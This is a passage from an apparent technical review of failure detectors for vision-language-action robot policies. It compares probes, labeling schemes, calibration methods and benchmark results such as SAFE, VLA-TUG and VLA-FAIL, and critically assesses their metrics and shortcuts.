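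Human labels correct much of this for $\pi_0$. After fine-tuning on human labels for uncertain rollouts, the same MLP reached 81.8%. It reached 75.1% when the labeled rollouts were chosen at random, and only 58.6% with human labels but no pseudo-labels. Training on the pseudo-labels first therefore helps even where they are misleading. Perhaps they make the head represent how the arm is moving, and a few correct labels are then enough to reverse its predictions.

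*FailureSpot* trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven, a harder split than SAFE's. The annotators labelled 15% of the rollouts, or roughly 14 to 22, depending on which total the percentage refers to. The table gives ROC-AUC on seen and then unseen tasks, for ranking whole rollouts and for distinguishing steps before the onset of failure from steps after it.

| Policy and what is ranked | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | FailureSpot-MLP | FailureSpot-LSTM |
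|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, rollouts | 78.4 / 67.7 | 59.5 / 63.2 | 86.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$, steps | 82.8 / 76.6 | 68.7 / 70.0 | 95.3 / 90.5 | 92.1 / 84.3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, rollouts | 68.3 / 69.5 | 83.1 / 73.4 | 90.8 / 82.6 | 76.3 / 78.3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, steps | 77.5 / 81.9 | 65.6 / 65.2 | 81.2 / 85.8 | 78.5 / 84.4 |
| OpenVLA, rollouts | 60.4 / 54.5 | 61.9 / 57.2 | 50.6 / 50.3 | 61.4 / 56.1 |
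| OpenVLA, steps | 61.3 / 64.7 | 64.1 / 67.7 | 74.5 / 63.0 | 75.0 / 66.5 |

On $\pi_0$, the method improves both ranking and timing on seen and unseen tasks. On OpenVLA, it scores about eleven points higher than SAFE-LSTM at separating steps on seen tasks, but slightly lower on unseen ones. One likely reason is that OpenVLA outputs a single action at a time, so successive outputs don't overlap and the consistency signal is weaker.

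A detector can probably also get a higher step-level score if its output rises over time, since the latest steps on LIBERO come mostly from failed rollouts. SAFE-MLP's output is a running sum that can only grow, and it separates failures from successes better by step than by rollout on all three policies. A step counter would have been a useful baseline.

### Contrast sets

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's labeling method but changes the rollouts. It uses contrast sets, which are small changes to a task that should not change what counts as success. In simulation, the researchers added objects that the instruction doesn't mention and that don't block the robot's normal path. They also had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each instruction. On a real Franka arm, they added toys, clutter and new backgrounds, reworded instructions, and in some rollouts changed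 both the scene and the words. Because the policy may act differently on an altered task, it attempts each one from the start, and the new rollout gets its own outcome label. In simulation, a filter discards new rollouts whose arm path nearly repeats an accepted one.

The pot rollout's eight labels are still all ones, so its early steps are still mislabelled. A rollout with a toy next to the stove adds eight zeros if the robot succeeds and eight more ones if it fails.

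The extra rollouts work against shortcuts based on the scene's appearance and the wording. A head that identifies the task by its usual sentence or table loses that cue when the wording or background changes, and a successful rollout on a cluttered table penalizes a head that treats clutter as a sign of failure. But contrast sets can create shortcuts too. In the simulated training data for OpenVLA, 18% of the original rollouts failed, compared with 44% of the altered ones, so an unfamiliar object became a fairly good predictor of failure. The overall results can't show which shortcuts the head lost or gained, but comparing the scores of successful rollouts with and without the unfamiliar object would show whether the head relies on that cue.

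Rajaprakash and colleagues tested under shifted conditions instead of using SAFE's split between seen and unseen tasks. These conditions included altered scenes in simulation, and new objects, new lighting and some new tasks on the real robot. The table shows F1 scores averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

| Method | $\pi_0$, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | $\pi_0$, real | $\pi_0$-FAST, real |
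|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from using contrast sets in training. Using them in calibration only moves the threshold, because the head's scores stay the same. For $\pi_0$ on the real robot, at every reported threshold, the full method has a higher F1 than SAFE but a lower F1 than a detector that raises an alarm on every rollout. Such a detector gets a high F1 when most rollouts fail, but the comparison still shows that the full method missed many failures.

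The study also reports a ROC-AUC, which rises from 0.26 to 0.38 for the real $\pi_0$. This is the area traced out by its calibrated thresholds rather than the usual ranking measure, so the values can't be compared with those of the other studies. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 on it. Pooling all the tested changes, including new lighting and textures, generally gave worse detectors than using only extra objects and paraphrases.

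### Better transfer or better timing

The four studies are hard to rank against each other because even the results for their shared baseline, SAFE-MLP, vary. On unseen LIBERO-10 rollouts of $\pi_0$, its ROC-AUC is 73.3% in the original study, 79.8% in the study by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, and 67.7% in *FailureSpot*, which trained it on fewer tasks. These differences are as large as many of the reported gains, so only comparisons within a study mean much.

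Hide-and-Seek has the broadest evidence of better results on unseen tasks, though such results can come from a detector that is better overall rather than one that transfers better. On VLABench, its new loss function raises scores on both seen and unseen tasks but barely changes the gap between them, which is 14.3 points compared with 14.7 for SAFE-MLP. The gap does shrink on LIBERO-10 and the xArm cubes.

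Hide-and-Seek's alarms are clearly better timed than SAFE-MLP's. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, its correct alarms came on average 2% of the rollout's length before the annotated onset, while SAFE-MLP's came 27% after it. Elapsed time is therefore unlikely to explain most of Hide-and-Seek's alarms, even though its balanced accuracy counts alarms at any step of a failed rollout, up to the time limit.

Precise onset labels seem to add little to transfer once the head has roughly located the failure. When Park and colleagues replaced the detector's guess of the onset with the annotated one, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks rose by only 0.2 points for OpenVLA and 3.2 for $\pi_0$. This was a weak test, because the onset is used in only the smaller of the two losses. FailureSpot relies on timestamps much more. Its gains on OpenVLA were in timing on seen tasks, but its large gains on $\pi_0$ show that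 timestamps can help transfer for some policies.

The temporal-difference loss mainly makes the predicted probabilities more accurate. It also improves ranking on unseen tasks for some policies if the head has a memory, but the result doesn't extend to a new environment. A head trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10 had a ROC-AUC of 53.7% on the WidowX robot and a Brier score of 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Contrast sets address changes in scene and wording, but their effect on entirely new tasks is largely untested.

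None of these methods can add information to frozen features. If the features don't encode a transparent glass in the arm's path, as in the earlier example, even perfect labels for the steps before the collision will give the same input a 1 in this rollout and a 0 in others, so the head can do no better than output the average label. Better labels could at most make the alarm sound sooner after the glass has fallen. Labels that begin before onset, as in VLA-TUG, have the same limit.

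An experiment by Rajaprakash and colleagues may show this limit for language. They instructed $\pi_0$ not to do a task it knew, and its success rate fell from above 90% to the 50% range, presumably because it often did the task anyway. Adding such rollouts to the head's training did not improve failure detection. The features may barely reflect the word "not", so that the head can't tell an obeyed instruction from an ignored one. Alternatively, the head might have needed more examples. Training a probe to detect the negation would help to decide between these explanations.

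A monitor with its own view of the scene could avoid the problem, but the one comparison by Park and colleagues provides little evidence on whether it would. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a separate vision-language model, to judge the camera images from OpenVLA's rollouts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. They conclude that the VLA's features hold a richer failure signal than the images alone. But Hide-and-Seek was trained on labelled rollouts of this policy, while Qwen3-VL was only prompted, so training could account for the difference. The two accuracies also don't show whether Qwen3-VL caught any of the failures that Hide-and-Seek missed.

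## VLA-TUG, warning before the failure happens

On unseen OpenVLA tasks, Hide-and-Seek's correct alarms came, on average, just before the failure became apparent. That is early enough to stop the robot but often too late to prevent the mistake. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues propose VLA-TUG, a probe trained to raise the alarm earlier. They suspected that a probe trained on steps after failure onset learns what a failed attempt looks like, such as a pot on the floor, rather than what leads to one. They therefore leave those steps out of training. They also set the alarm threshold to limit missed failures as well as false alarms, and test the probe on tasks that differ from the training tasks to varying degrees.

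### What the probe reads

VLA-TUG uses features from the vision-language backbones of two VLAs, taken at layer 18 in $\pi_{0.5}$ and layer 16 in NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, VLA-TUG averages the backbone's vectors separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. Each average has 2,048 numbers, and the three together form an input $e_t$ of 6,144 numbers. Changes in the wrist view therefore appear in a separate part of the input, but averaging over each camera's patches still weakens a cue confined to a single patch.

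The input contains nothing from the action expert. Yu and colleagues found their best signal there, just before the action output, but they were looking for failures that had already begun. Podolinsky and colleagues did not compare layers systematically, so a better source for early warnings may exist.

An LSTM with 256 hidden units takes in the sequence of inputs and keeps a memory $u_t$, which feeds three small heads. The first outputs the failure score, $s_t = \sigma(g_s(u_t))$. The second gives probabilities for ten failure modes, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress. The third learns to match a text embedding of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". These embeddings come from CLIP, the image-and-text model, and are used only during training. The whole probe has 6.6 million weights and adds 0.12 milliseconds to a policy call of 54 milliseconds.

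The training loss is the sum of one term per head. The two extra heads don't clearly help detection. When Podolinsky and colleagues removed both, early detection on unseen tasks improved in four of five simulated settings, though most of these gains were smaller than the variation between splits.

### Four ways to label a failed rollout

The labels require a time of failure for each failed rollout. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, estimated the failure mode and time from the whole video, refined the time using a slowed clip, and then described each three-second window in a few words. The failure time follows the definition of failure onset in *SAFE*.

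Podolinsky and colleagues compared four labeling schemes. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a robot drops a pot at step 5 of 8 and then stands still. Two schemes use a window before the onset. This window is two steps long here and about 2.4 seconds long in the experiments. A dash marks a step that training ignores.

| Scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
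| Pre-onset (VLA-TUG) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Onset window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Post-onset | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole trajectory (SAFE) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four schemes label every step of a successful rollout 0. Labeling steps 6 to 8 with 0 as well would teach the head to associate a pot on the floor with success. Labeling them 1 is correct, but it adds many easy examples to the training data. The head can then lower its loss considerably by recognizing the pot on the floor, without learning anything about the loose grip that came before.

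Leaving these steps out also weakens the elapsed-time shortcut. If the failed rollouts end at the onset, a late step is weaker evidence of failure.

Pre-onset labels mark step 1 as a failure, although the robot has not yet touched the pot. Yu and colleagues instead treat the steps before onset as reliable, because they want to correct the policy only once it has gone wrong. Both choices suit their purposes. Ignoring the effect of the class weights, VLA-TUG's score estimates the chance that a rollout that has not yet failed will fail. A safety critic with a discount factor of 1 learns a similar quantity.

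Yu and colleagues had the multimodal model GPT-5.5 mark the onset of failure in 200 simulated failures. Its label was within one action chunk of a human label in 80% of them and within two in 95%. Errors of that size matter more for VLA-TUG than for most detectors, because the onset determines which steps it trains on and which alarms count as early.

### A score for early warnings, and its chance level

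Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected early only if the first alarm comes at or before the onset. Let $D(f)$ be the share of failures detected early when the false-alarm rate is $f$. Their main metric is the area under this curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, beyond which they consider a detector impractical:

$$A = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} D(f)\,df .$$

A perfect detector has an area of 100%. The chance level is 20%, not the 50% of an ordinary ROC-AUC. Suppose a detector draws a random number at the start of each rollout and raises the alarm immediately if the number is above the threshold. It flags failures and successes equally often, so $D(f) = f$ and

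$$A = \frac{1}{0.4}\cdot\frac{0.4^2}{2} = 0.2 .$$

One of the distance baselines scored exactly 20.0 in every split of one setting, as such a detector would.

Random alarms spread over the whole rollout would score below 20, because some alarms on failed rollouts would come after the onset. A detector that recognizes failures well but late can therefore have an area below 20. An alarm at the first step also gets full credit.

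### From new tasks to new skills

Most of the test data come from *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark with five levels of difficulty, each of which adds a further kind of change to the scene or the instruction. Podolinsky and colleagues used the first three levels, which shift objects slightly, shift them further, and rearrange the scene, for example by swapping the target with another object. They did not test on the other two, which change the objects' appearance and reword the instructions. GR00T attempted 218 tasks, about ten times each, and failed in 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts, or 58%.

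Podolinsky and colleagues held out tasks from this set in three ways:

- The new-task split holds out 43 individual tasks. Similar tasks can remain in training.
- The new-signature split holds out 56 tasks whose combination of skill, object, spatial relation, landmark and task length does not occur in training, although the parts do.
- The new-skill split holds out every task that uses one skill, such as stacking objects or pushing a button. They repeated it for each of eight skills.

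The VLA-TUG evaluation also includes LIBERO-10 scenes with partly hidden objects, taken from *LIBERO-Occ*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made these scenes by placing an extra object between the main camera and something the task requires. They kept a scene only if the original demonstration still succeeded, so the obstruction hides information without making the task impossible. With only the main camera, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 83% of the original LIBERO-10 rollouts and 19% of the occluded ones.

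Podolinsky and colleagues also gave the policies a wrist camera, and ran each policy in 250 occluded and 250 clear rollouts. $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in 110 of its 500 rollouts, so it succeeded in at least 56% of the occluded ones. The two studies trained their policies separately, but the wrist camera probably shows much of what the extra object hides. VLA-TUG receives features from both cameras, so it benefits from the wrist view too.

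The real-world test used a Kinova arm and eight tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a toy mushroom on a plate. GR00T failed in 254 of 399 rollouts. Each split held out one task.

The table gives the early-detection area, in per cent, first for seen tasks and then for unseen tasks. All methods take the same 6,144 numbers as input, so SAFE does not use the final-layer features that Gu and colleagues designed it for.

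| Setting | VLA-TUG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with occlusion, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10 with occlusion, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new signature | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
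| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Real robot | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

The new-skill split is the hardest test of transfer. VLA-TUG scores 39.0 there, SAFE-LSTM 30.1 and SAFE-MLP 23.5. The reported 30% lead over SAFE-LSTM is relative to SAFE-LSTM's score. VLA-TUG scores 19 points above random alarms, SAFE-LSTM 10 and SAFE-MLP between 3 and 4. Each method's average over eight skills is uncertain by about three points, so VLA-TUG's lead is probably real.

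Still, VLA-TUG is about 48 points above chance on seen tasks and keeps only 40% of that advantage when the skill is new. As with SAFE on the Franka arm, the features probably contain much of the information needed to predict failures on the new skill, because each held-out skill is among the training skills in the other seven splits, where the probe does well overall.

Mahalanobis distance has the same problem, but worse. In the new-skill setting, it scores the best of the four methods on seen tasks and the worst on unseen ones, where its score falls below 20. A monitor based on actions alone also did worse than SAFE here, although its developers report that it does better.

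VLA-TUG's margin over SAFE-LSTM grows from about zero on new tasks to 6 points on new signatures and 9 on new skills, which fits the claim that it transfers better as the tasks become less familiar. But SAFE-MLP almost matches VLA-TUG on new signatures. The new-task and new-signature splits also each use the same set of unseen tasks for every run, so the small differences between runs don't show how much the result would change with other tasks.

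On the real robot, VLA-TUG scores 25.8, less than six points above chance and less than one point above SAFE-LSTM. The standard deviation across splits is 11.6 points and there are only eight tasks, so the lead over chance could be luck. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time one second later, SAFE-LSTM scored higher than VLA-TUG. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TUG kept its rank with a shift of two seconds. They did not test moving the failure times earlier, which would show whether some alarms count as early only because the failure was labeled late.

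### What makes the alarms early

The choice of labels seems to explain VLA-TUG's gain on new skills. With SAFE's whole-trajectory labels, VLA-TUG's network scored 21.6, which is close to chance and lower than SAFE-LSTM. Pre-onset labels raised the score to 39.0, while onset-window labels gave 25.5 and post-onset labels gave 17.0. The metric's design puts post-onset labels at a disadvantage, since they train the network to raise alarms that the metric doesn't count.

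This advantage didn't appear in every test. On the new-task split, three of the four schemes scored between 38 and 40 on unseen tasks. On LIBERO-10 with $\pi_{0.5}$, whole-trajectory labels scored slightly higher than pre-onset labels, but the difference was smaller than the variation between splits.

The head did much better when earlier steps also counted as failures, not just the last 2.4 seconds before onset. This suggests that the alarms don't rely mainly on physical warning signs, such as a slipping grip, which should appear mostly in those last seconds. The head may instead be recognizing situations in which the policy often fails, perhaps from the scene and instruction alone. In 37% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, the robot acted on the wrong object, on average less than six seconds into the rollout. The head could predict such a failure before the arm moves if the instruction names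 an easily confused object.

On seen tasks, a detector could score well just by recognizing the task. Suppose half of the tasks fail 90% of the time and the other half 26%, which averages to GR00T's failure rate of 58%. A detector that always scores the hard tasks higher, and otherwise guesses at random, can flag every rollout of a hard task at the first step. This catches 78% of failures and wrongly flags 12% of successes. The detector's early-detection area is about 69%, similar to VLA-TUG's on seen LIBERO-X tasks.

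A detector could take a similar shortcut in the occluded setting, even on unseen tasks, by recognizing only the extra object. If all 110 failures of $\pi_{0.5}$ came from occluded rollouts, such a detector would score about 55, more than VLA-TUG's 47.9 on unseen tasks. Some failures surely came from clear scenes, which would lower the detector's score. Scoring each rollout by its first step alone would show how much of VLA-TUG's result comes from such cues.

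Such forecasts can still be useful to an operator, and may even help with some shared blind spots. The head can learn that the policy often fails in a certain type of scene, even if the head doesn't represent the object that causes the failures. This works only if similar scenes appear in the training data.

### A threshold that also limits missed failures

To limit missed failures as well as false alarms, VLA-TUG replaces conformal calibration with Learn-then-Test, a general method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate, a minimum $\beta$ for the early-detection rate and an error probability $\delta$, here 10%. The method returns a set of thresholds. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every threshold $h$ in the set satisfies

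$$\text{false-alarm rate}(h) \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \text{early-detection rate}(h) \ge \beta .$$

To test a threshold, the method assumes that it violates at least one of these targets and asks how surprising the calibration results would then be. Suppose that $k_s$ of $n_s$ successful calibration rollouts raise an alarm, and that $k_f$ of $n_f$ failed ones raise none by the onset. The two $p$-values are binomial probabilities:

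$$p_1 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_s,\alpha)\le k_s\big), \qquad p_2 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_f,1-\beta)\le k_f\big).$$

The threshold passes only if the larger of the two is small enough, so it has to meet both targets convincingly.

With 181 candidate thresholds, a bad one could pass the test by chance. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore put the thresholds in order and test upward from 40 starting points, stopping each sequence when a threshold fails. Each sequence gets an equal share of the error probability, $0.1/40 = 0.0025$. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the highest early-detection rate on the calibration data.

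This makes the test strict. With 80 successful calibration rollouts and a 20% limit on the false-alarm rate, a threshold passes only if it raises at most 6 false alarms (7.5%). With 7, the $p$-value is about 0.005, which is too high to pass.

If no threshold passes, the method abstains, which means the calibration data can't support the requested rates. But whether it abstains depends on rollouts of seen tasks, so the user gets no warning if the detector will do badly on a new task.

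On the real robot, each split had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration. Even with no false alarms among 14 rollouts, the $p$-value for a 20% false-alarm limit is $0.8^{14}$, or 0.044, which is above the 0.0025 threshold. Passing the test would require at least 27 successful rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore tested the guarantees only on LIBERO-X.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

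Limits on both error rates also give a lower limit on precision. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that fail. Early detections are only some of all detections, so the total detection rate is at least $\beta$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose 30% of rollouts fail, and the detector catches at least 60% of failures early and raises false alarms on at most 20% of successes. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it flags at least 180 of the 300 failures and at most 140 of the 700 successes. At least 56% of its alarms are therefore correct (180 of 320 in the worst case).

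VLA-TUG did not achieve a 60% early-detection guarantee at that false-alarm limit. The highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test certified jointly with a 20% false-alarm limit in at least half of the runs was 35%. At a 30% failure rate, the bound is then only 43%.

The study reports bounds of 58–71% on LIBERO-X, but random alarms would be right 58% of the time because 58% of the rollouts fail. The lowest bound comes from pairing a 15% false-alarm limit with a 15% early-detection target. A random detector can have these same rates, so that bound is just the failure rate. The bounds also require a good estimate of the failure rate $\pi$, which can change when the robot moves to new tasks.

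### Whether the limits hold on unseen tasks

On seen tasks, every certified run met both targets. Max-conformal calibration, which sets one threshold from the highest scores of successful rollouts, met its false-alarm limit in 57–71% of runs. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers only the average false-alarm rate. With a 20% limit, that average was 19.2% in the VLA-TUG experiments. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), too, many individual detectors exceeded the limit although the average met it.

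Neither guarantee formally covers unseen tasks. The table shows how often the targets held on those tasks. The Learn-then-Test percentages include only the certified runs, while the max-conformal percentages include all 14.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Certified runs | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Max-conformal: false-alarm limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
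| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

The study's summary contrasts up to 86% for VLA-TUG with at most 21% for the baselines, but it omits some results from the full table. Functional conformal calibration met the 15% limit in 29% of runs. At a 10% limit, Learn-then-Test certified nothing, while max-conformal met the limit in 50% of runs and functional conformal in 36%.

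Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage probably comes from its safety margin. With a 20% false-alarm limit, its thresholds gave 10.4% false alarms on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones, and detected 37.0% of failures on unseen tasks early. Max-conformal with a 10% limit gave almost the same results, at 9.3%, 15.6% and 35.3%. An engineer could therefore get a similar detector by setting the conformal limit to half the acceptable false-alarm rate. Learn-then-Test bases its margin on the amount of data and the desired confidence, which is more principled but doesn't make the scores transfer better. The runs it certified may also have been easier.

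### Naming the failure and correcting it

The failure-mode head is meant to show what kind of correction the robot needs. Podolinsky and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy at the first alarm, so that rare failure modes count as much as common ones. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, its top prediction was right 20–26% of the time, compared with 14% for always predicting the most common mode. The correct mode was among its top three predictions 56–60% of the time, compared with 43% for three random guesses.

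On unseen real-robot tasks, the head's top guess at the failure mode was right 21.7% of the time, against 20% for random guessing among the five classes. The correct mode was among its top three guesses 70.4% of the time, against 60% by chance. Even at the annotated failure time, the top guess was right in only 12.1% of cases. The head therefore gives little basis for choosing a correction on a new real-world task.

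Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated corrections on a few selected rollouts. In one simulated task, VLA-TUG raised an alarm before the robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. A simple rule paused the policy and moved the gripper towards the correct compartment, and the policy then completed the task. For a predicted grasp failure, the rule moves the gripper sideways, and for most other failure modes the policy plans again from its current position. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure success rates with and without these corrections. Such a comparison would need a control that applies the same corrections at random times, since a pause or a nudge might help some attempts even if the alarm were inaccurate.

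## VLA-FAIL and progress probes, detectors trained without failed rollouts

Nearly all the detectors described so far learned from failed rollouts, and VLA-TUG's largest simulated dataset had more than a thousand failures. On a real robot, failures take time and can damage equipment, so engineers who have just fine-tuned a VLA may have few recordings of them. A detector trained on failures may also miss kinds of failure absent from its training data, as in the earlier example of the cup tipping over. Successful demonstrations are easier to get because fine-tuning a VLA already requires them.

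Two methods learn from demonstrations alone. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) checks whether the policy's features resemble those it produces on its fine-tuning data, and whether its successive plans agree. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) checks whether the task is advancing on schedule.

### Distance from familiar features

VLA-FAIL takes its features from the last layer before the actions, as SAFE does. It measures only their distance from the fine-tuning data, whereas SAFE's distance baselines also store features from failed rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller X-VLA. In both, this layer produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each action in the chunk.

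Both policies use flow matching, which starts from random noise, so the features normally differ between two calls on the same image. To remove this variation, VLA-FAIL draws the noise once, keeps it, and takes the features at the start of flow matching ($\tau = 0$), where pure noise is the normal input. Let $f_k(o)$ be the vector for the $k$-th action given observation $o$. One pass through the fine-tuning data gives its mean $\mu_k$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which describes how the features vary together. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over the chunk:

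$$D(o) = \max_k\, (f_k(o)-\mu_k)^\top (\Sigma_k + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_k(o)-\mu_k).$$

The small constant $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ only ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

Suppose there are just two features, $x$ and $y$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Leaving out $\lambda$, the squared distance is

$$D = \frac{x^2 - 1.8\,xy + y^2}{0.19}.$$

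The point $(2, 2)$ has a squared distance of $0.8/0.19$, or about 4.2. The point $(1, -1)$ is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its squared distance is $3.8/0.19 = 20$ because its two values, though not unusual alone, rarely occur together in the training data.

Using one mean and one covariance for all positions in the chunk, instead of separate statistics for each, lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for X-VLA on a toy-kitchen task from 100% to 67%. The AUPRC can also depend on the noise draw. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same task, it averaged 62% over three draws, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 82%. Without failed rollouts, an engineer has no obvious way to tell which draws work well.

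### Disagreement between successive plans

The second signal uses only the policy's actions. In most of the real-robot tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ planned 20 actions, executed ten and planned again, so the last ten actions of the old plan covered the same period as the first ten of the new one. VLA-FAIL averages the difference between the gripper positions in the two plans and divides it by how far the new plan moves, since a given mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. It then smooths the result $\hat c_t$ over time:

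$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat c_t.$$

The smoothing prevents a single change of plan from raising the alarm, but it also delays detection. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant level, the score takes seven policy calls to reach half that level.

The detector raises an alarm if either signal reaches its threshold:

$$D(o_t) \ge h_D \quad\text{or}\quad c_t \ge h_c .$$

Each threshold comes from conformal calibration on successful rollouts with a 5% false-alarm target. The real-robot experiments had only 20 such rollouts per task, so the rule given earlier sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. One unusual success can therefore make the detector miss many failures. The two signals can also raise false alarms on different rollouts, so the combined false-alarm rate can approach 10% even if each signal meets its 5% target.

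### Each signal alone and together

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. The table gives AUPRC in per cent, first for $\pi_{0.5}$ and then for X-VLA. A random detector's AUPRC would equal the failure rate.

| Tasks | Failure rate | Distance alone | Consistency alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 44 / 54 | 73 / 83 | 95 / 92 | 81 / 86 |
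| Cubes into a drawer | 28 / 29 | 69 / 90 | 62 / 83 | 68 / 91 |
| Nesting cups | 31 / 47 | 58 / 78 | 60 / 97 | 63 / 93 |
| Toy kitchen | 53 / 45 | 62 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 74 / 100 |
| Stacking T-shapes | 68 / 79 | 95 / 97 | 95 / 98 | 96 / 98 |
| Cup into a mixer | 36 / 66 | 77 / 98 | 85 / 97 | 79 / 97 |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 17 / 36 | 64 / 87 | 75 / 96 | 72 / 94 |

Over the six real tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, consistency alone averages 83%, compared with 77% for the combination and 72% for distance. Seligmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, and it does avoid the weaker signal's worst results. They combine the signals by ranking the rollouts on each one and keeping the more alarming rank, so a successful rollout that looks unusual on either signal moves up the list.

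Combining the two signals helps more clearly at fixed thresholds. When $\pi_{0.5}$ stacked T-shapes, consistency caught 35% of the failures, distance 53% and the combination 66%, all without a false alarm. On the drawer task, the combination caught 69% of the failures, compared with 50% and 61% for the separate signals, but it also flagged a third of the successes. The distance signal needs no smoothing and often responds earlier, so it can be useful even where it is less accurate.

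The distance signal does better when a policy retries the same movement in a loop or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the situation, because the policy's plans agree with one another while its features drift from the fine-tuning data. When the arm jerks from one plan to another, the features can stay close to those from the fine-tuning data, and then only the consistency signal raises an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues show an example of this, and others in which both signals stayed normal for too long. They warn that the detector can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction.

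An independent test suggests that consistency is a poor early warning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tested four label-free detectors, including a similar check on the actions of OpenVLA-OFT, and they did little better than chance over the first five policy calls. The consistency check scored 52% over those calls. By about the twelfth call, it had reached at least 70% among the episodes still running. But this policy executed each chunk in full, so the plans did not overlap, and the check could compare only the last action of one chunk with the first action of the next.

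### Harmless novelty

Because the distance signal needs no failure labels, it can flag a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, but it can also flag a harmless new scene. The real-robot tests provide little evidence about this problem. The new setups changed the positions, colors or number of objects, and the policies failed in most of them, so a detector that only recognized new setups would do fairly well. Seligmann and colleagues don't report how often the detector raised an alarm when the policy succeeded in a new setup.

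LIBERO-Plus is a better test, since $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 77–90% of its altered scenes. The study's recall and balanced accuracy imply that the distance signal flagged only 4–6% of the successes there, but it caught only 20–44% of the failures. The calibration rollouts came from the same altered scenes, so harmless changes to the scenes had already raised the threshold. This led to missed failures instead of false alarms.

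With X-VLA, the distance signal caught every failure in all four LIBERO-Plus suites and raised false alarms on 1–7% of successful episodes. The policy's features therefore matter a great deal, although episode length may also have helped. The study ran every real-robot episode to the time limit, whatever its outcome, but doesn't describe doing the same in simulation.

### How a progress probe raises an alarm

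A progress probe estimates how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the target at step $t$ is

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

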